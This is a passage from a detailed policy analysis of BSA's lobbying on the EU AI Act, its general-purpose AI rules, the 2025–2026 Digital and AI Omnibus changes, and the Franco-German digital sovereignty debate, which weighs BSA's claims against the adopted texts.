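On 27 November 2023, during the deadlock, BSA and five other technology associations published the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, again without a named speaker. They opposed classing models as "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria with no clear link to the risk of the finished system. They also opposed new duties on copyrighted training data, because EU copyright law already let rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. And they asked for a formal mechanism for model providers to share information about "model capabilities and limitations" with the companies using their models.

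That last request was a change from 2022. It would require a model's developer to share information, which would partly address the small firms' complaint that they could not see inside the models they bought. It would also help BSA members that build products on other companies' models.

The statement is also relevant to the charge about Microsoft. In a paper of 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft had argued for rules that focused "only on the most capable category of models". Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models. The associations' statement was closer to Google's position, although Microsoft was a BSA member and Google was not. BSA signed a text that Microsoft would probably have worded differently, but a joint text is a compromise, so this doesn't prove that BSA disagreed with Microsoft.

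The European DIGITAL SME Alliance supported a special tier. Before the last round of talks, it asked for outside assessment of the largest, market-dominating models and lighter treatment for smaller developers. Its president, Oliver Grün, otherwise agreed with much of BSA's argument, saying the law should essentially regulate only applications, according to their risk.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Quattrocchi congratulated them the next day in a BSA statement (2023) and said the remaining technical details would be "fundamental for how AI is developed and deployed in the EU". He did not mention general-purpose AI.

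### BSA's requests and the adopted text

The adopted act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which BSA had argued for leaving out of the law. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out duties for all providers of these models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that want to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

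These duties are much lighter than the high-risk ones, and the act does not treat a model as high-risk merely because someone could use it that way. A firm that turns a language model into a tool for ranking job applicants is normally the provider of the high-risk system and has the heavier duties. An employer that buys a general chatbot and repurposes it to rank applicants can also become the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*. This part of the act closely follows the use-based argument.

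The act also includes the information sharing that the coalition requested. Developers must give companies building on their models enough information to understand the models' "capabilities and limitations" and to comply with the act, subject to protection for trade secrets. The November statement uses the same phrase, but small firms and other critics had asked for similar help, so the shared wording alone doesn't show that BSA's coalition secured the provision.

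The outcome on open source was mixed. Developers who publish a model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and other key information under a free licence do not have to supply the two sets of documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. On copyright, the act relies on the existing opt-out, as the associations had wanted, but requires developers to have a policy for respecting it. It also adds a duty to publish a summary of training content, which the associations had opposed.

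The associations' clearest defeat after the failed exclusion was over "high impact" models. The act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Lawmakers also made the computing power used in training one sign of such capabilities. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and test the models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

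The argument from use is weakest here. The act's preamble mentions the danger that a model could make weapons easier to develop. Someone who uses a model for that purpose will not carry out a conformity assessment first, so a duty on the user would not prevent the harm, and the developer is the company best placed to do so. For harms of this kind, a regulator cannot wait until it knows how a model will be used, although the associations were right that capability is not the same as risk.

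### Boué's remark of November 2024

Boué discussed the finished act in an article that BSA (2024) shared on 27 November 2024. BSA credited the article to the Economist, but the link leads to Economist Impact, a separate business in the same group. He said the act's approach took account of risks across the AI value chain (the companies that build, adapt and use a model) "rather than regulating the underlying models". His example of what "the act is targeting" was a company that licenses a model and refines it with its own data, "which can introduce bias".

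The passage BSA reproduced begins with "This is the right approach" and omits the description before it. Boué's last sentence shows that he was talking about the AI Act, and he most likely meant its classification of systems by use. The remark is accurate for the high-risk rules. In the hiring example, the act does place the main duties on the firm that adapts the model and may introduce bias in doing so.

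Boué's remark is wrong as a description of the whole act. The Centre for Future Generations writes that the EU decided to regulate general-purpose AI "at the underlying model level", and the act's chapter on such models does that. The chapter's duties did not apply until August 2025, but they were already law when he spoke. His remark describes the law BSA had asked for in 2022 better than the one the EU adopted.

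Neither this remark nor his April 2021 statement addresses severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In 2021 Boué accepted that some uses of AI "may bear significant risks", without naming any, and in 2024 the only harm he named was bias. The November 2023 joint statement came closer when it opposed the "high impact" category, but it discussed how to classify models, not what the most capable ones might do.

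## Applying and simplifying the rules, 2025 and 2026

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. BSA had failed to keep these models out of the law, so it argued about which models and companies the duties covered and how long companies had to prepare. Boué's colleague Hadrien Valembois made most of these arguments. Boué wrote two articles that autumn on the wider state of EU digital law, and in June 2026 he spoke for BSA against rules that would favour European suppliers.

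### Which models the duties cover

The act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, so it can be unclear whether smaller or more specialised models qualify. The Commission therefore proposed a numerical test based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Its final guidelines set the threshold at 10²³ operations for models that generate language, images or video.

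In a BSA (2025) statement on 21 May, while the guidelines were still in draft, Valembois called this kind of test "an arbitrary threshold". BSA pointed out that the EU's AI Office expected to revise the number as technology changed, which would make it hard for companies to plan. It wanted the Commission to ask whether a model's core capabilities posed the significant risks that the act covers. Under its proposal, a company adapting someone else's model would take on a developer's duties only if it significantly increased those capabilities and risks. Valembois gave the example of a company that adjusts a model to filter emails.

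The final guidelines largely deal with that example. They treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and an email filter needs far less. BSA's alternative would probably have made planning harder, because a company can estimate compute before training but has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. A test based on risk would also have narrowed the law, because the act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models whether or not they are dangerous.

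### Late guidance and the code of practice

The Commission published the final guidelines on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began. In another BSA (2025) statement, Valembois said that such late guidance, "with no grace period", created avoidable uncertainty. BSA said that before the guidelines came out, many companies could not tell whether the duties applied to them.

The complaint is reasonable for a company with a model near the threshold, but "no grace period" is an exaggeration. The duties had been law for a year, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine the developers of these models until August 2026.

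Companies had also been waiting for the code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties. When it appeared in July 2025, Valembois welcomed its "additional flexibility", its reference to the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, and its closer fit with the scope of the act, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). BSA also approved of stronger protection for trade secrets, but found the chapters on copyright and systemic risk "complex and burdensome". It said companies might be unable in practice to disclose some of the details required by the template for summarising training data.

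Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had criticised the drafting of the code in a joint report in April 2025. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the two groups found model developers were invited to separate workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American companies took part, including Google, OpenAI and BSA's member Microsoft. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller firms were mostly limited to voting for questions and comments by emoji on an online platform. The report concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI.

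A Commission spokesperson replied that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for developers. The Commission had a practical reason to consult developers closely, since a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it, but being able to refuse also gave them bargaining power. The findings concern BSA's largest members more than BSA itself, which Kroet does not mention. The report also came out about ten weeks before the final code, so it cannot show who secured the late changes that Valembois welcomed.

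### Boué's two articles

In October 2025 the Commission published two AI strategies on the same day, one on getting businesses and public bodies to use AI and the other on AI in science. Boué responded in a signed BSA article, *EU: Master of Frameworks*, writing that Europe had "an expanding library of frameworks on AI" while businesses were "still waiting on a user manual". He wanted guidance well before each deadline, predictable enforcement across borders, and a willingness to change conflicting rules. He also noted that many member states had not yet named authorities to enforce the AI Act.

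The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 14 months before the strategies came out. Boué wrote that they came "less than a year after" it entered into force. He may have been counting from February 2025, when the first rules began to apply.

He also compared the 13.5 per cent of EU companies using AI in 2024 with a target of 75 per cent for 2030. The 2024 figure matches data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the target covers companies that use at least one of AI, cloud computing or big data. Eurostat's figure for AI also rose to 20 per cent in 2025. Companies were adopting AI quickly while Boué was complaining of late guidance, so unclear rules were probably not the main obstacle.

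Boué quoted the Commission's promise that there would be "no stopping the clock" on the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's high-risk duties in the AI Omnibus. This accompanied the Digital Omnibus, a wider set of proposed changes to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. In his second article, BSA's *Big Answers to Big Questions*, Boué called the proposals "something of a collective exhale" for the enterprise software industry.

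#### One place to report incidents

The changes he welcomed included a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. At present, a cloud company that suffers an attack may have to send an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and report a breach of personal data within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), often to different authorities. The new system would let it send both through one portal.

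Boué acknowledged that the Commission had not harmonised the thresholds and deadlines for reporting. A company would still have to work out which laws applied and meet each law's requirements. Valembois made this point in a March 2026 Business Software Alliance statement, saying that "reporting once should truly mean reporting once". The portal would also not end the duplication Boué had opposed in the NIS debate, in which a supplier and its customer both report the same failure.

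#### A narrower definition of personal data

The Digital Omnibus would also change what counts as personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes that only it can match to the names, then sends the records to an analytics company. Under the proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no means of identifying the patients that it was reasonably likely to use. The company could then analyse the records, or train AI on them, without following the GDPR.

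Boué said the change could make member states more consistent in how they treat coded or aggregated data, an everyday concern for software companies. He acknowledged that it had angered members of Parliament and civil society groups. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by Max Schrems, objected that the definition would depend on what each company could do, or said it could do, with the data. People and regulators would struggle to check such a claim from outside the company. Records that are anonymous to one company may also identify someone once another company combines them with its own data. Before the proposals appeared, the *Digital Omnibus Simplification Paper* had warned that "the simplification process will instead become a deregulation process".

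Parliament and the Council have still not agreed on this part of the package, so the single entry point and the new definition remain proposals. Freshfields (2026) expected a deal on data and cybersecurity in the first half of 2027.

### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus moved faster because the act's main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies can show they meet these duties by following technical standards, but the standards were not ready. The Commission proposed postponing the duties until standards, common specifications or guidelines were available, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Boué wrote in November that "the clock won't start ticking" until the necessary guidance was in place. He left out the proposal's final deadlines, December 2027 and August 2028, after which the duties would apply even without the standards.

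Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. BSA and 14 other associations supported that change in the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 10 April 2026. Companies would know when the duties began, but the start date would no longer be tied to standards, a link Boué had praised.

The associations also had three requests about what the duties should cover and when:

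- **Products.** They wanted existing product safety laws, such as those for machinery and medical devices, to take the lead on AI built into products. The final agreement did this only for machinery, and it lets the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026).
- **Labelling.** They asked for 12 months' grace before companies had to mark AI-generated content, for both old and new systems. The Commission had proposed six months for systems already on the market, and the final agreement allowed four.
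- **Registration.** They wanted to exempt systems that fall within a high-risk area but that the developer judges not to be high-risk. Negotiators kept the duty to register them, though in a lighter form.

The request on registration was the hardest to justify. A company that sells a tool for sorting job applications can decide that the tool does only preparatory work and is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties. If the company did not have to register that decision, the authorities might not know that the tool existed or that the company had exempted it.

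Valembois had already complained in BSA's *Europe's AI Omnibus* (2026) that Parliament and the Council were undoing the Commission's work. He objected especially to limits on using personal data to detect bias. A developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, for example, to test whether a hiring tool disadvantages a minority, but collecting such data is itself risky. When negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, he said in BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026) that it "dilutes or reverses" many of the proposals. He counted only two real simplifications, the high-risk delay and the machinery exemption.

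The result was better for BSA than that count suggests, because its members gained more than a year before the high-risk duties apply to the AI they build into business software. The delay harms job applicants, among others, because they will wait longer for the act's protection against biased tools.

The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk deadline, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules. A news report on longform.social gives the new dates for marking content and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision.

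| Requirement | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The law also prohibits more uses of AI and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The associations had supported banning systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

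### Digital sovereignty

Boué warned in his November 2025 article that digital sovereignty, if done badly, could "harden into digital protectionism". The dispute over cloud certification had already raised the question of whether a supplier's nationality should count. In 2026 France and Germany took up that question for digital services in general.

The two countries had set up a task force to define a European digital service and develop indicators of sovereignty, as Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* reports. The task force's consultation asked where a company has its registered office, staff, research and subcontractors. Boué responded in a statement from BSA (2026) on 5 June 2026, the day the consultation closed. He said that Europe's protection came from the ability to "govern, audit, and mitigate risk", "not where a company files its ...". He added that criteria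 based on origin would raise costs, reduce access to the best security products and risk conflicting with the EU's trade commitments.

BSA's full submission, *Response to the Digital Sovereignty Task Force* (2026), lists Boué as its contact and is more flexible. BSA rejects minimum shares of European staff, researchers or subcontractors, but would allow bidders extra points for such measures where they are relevant to the risk. It also accepts that the location of data and of critical technical support can matter for highly sensitive uses. Its main alternative is interoperability, which would let customers change suppliers or use several at once. BSA warns that relying on a single European set of cloud services would also be risky.

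The argument for considering a cloud provider's ownership is that it can create a risk an audit may not reveal. Suppose a European hospital keeps its records on an American cloud service with excellent security. Encryption can prevent others from reading the records, but it can't keep the service running if the US government orders the parent company to cut the hospital off. Using several suppliers helps only if they are not all subject to the same government. Being able to move its systems quickly would reduce the hospital's risk, but moving years of records and specialised software can be slow and expensive.

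Europe's current dependence on American software strengthens this argument. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that American firms dominate almost all major layers of software. Some large customers share the concern. In their *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty*, the business technology users' associations Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and VOICE say they want AI to stay "free from extraterritorial legal regimes".

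Ownership is still a crude test, because a European supplier may have poor security or depend on American software itself. But Boué's reference to "corporate papers" understates how much ownership matters, since a parent company's home country affects which government can give it orders.

France and Germany kept an ownership criterion in the joint paper they published on 17 June, which appears in the German digital ministry's announcement, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). One of the paper's measures is to use suppliers whose top holding company has its headquarters in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country. An American company could not meet the EU headquarters criterion simply by registering a subsidiary in Ireland. The paper also treats the location of staff and research as possible indicators but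 sets no minimum share for either, which is closer to what BSA had asked for.

Industry reactions differed. Stéfane Fermigier, co-chair of the French open-source business association CNLL, wrote in *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that the paper adopted several ideas his group and its European partners had long defended, but left others out entirely. The internet industry association eco (2026), which had signed the April statement on the AI Omnibus with BSA, welcomed the paper but opposed blanket rules on country of origin. BSA's members may also have different interests. In the German announcement, France's digital minister cited a partnership between SAP, a BSA member, and the French AI developer Mistral as an example of sovereign European AI.

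The French and German governments want their joint paper to influence EU legislation, above all the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission had proposed on 3 June. The paper is not itself a law or a draft law. CADA would create four levels of assurance for cloud sovereignty and an "open source first" principle for public purchasing, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). The act's criteria would help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is protected enough from foreign control.

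In a separate BSA (2026) statement on the day of the proposal, Boué said the Commission had identified "real challenges" but had chosen instruments that "go considerably further than security policy". BSA objected to requirements based on ownership, rules on where data must be kept, and broad powers to tighten the requirements later. It had already warned against ownership and localisation restrictions in July 2025, before there was a text.

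By contrast, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public bodies move to open-source and interoperable European services, partly because of the legal threshold for applying its stricter levels. If they are right, BSA's members have less to lose than Boué's statement suggests.

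In early December 2026, CADA was still a proposal that needed the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. Parliament had a draft report. One open question was whether sovereignty requirements should extend beyond public bodies to private operators of critical services. Connect Europe, which represents European telecoms companies, supports the proposal but urged caution on that extension, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.
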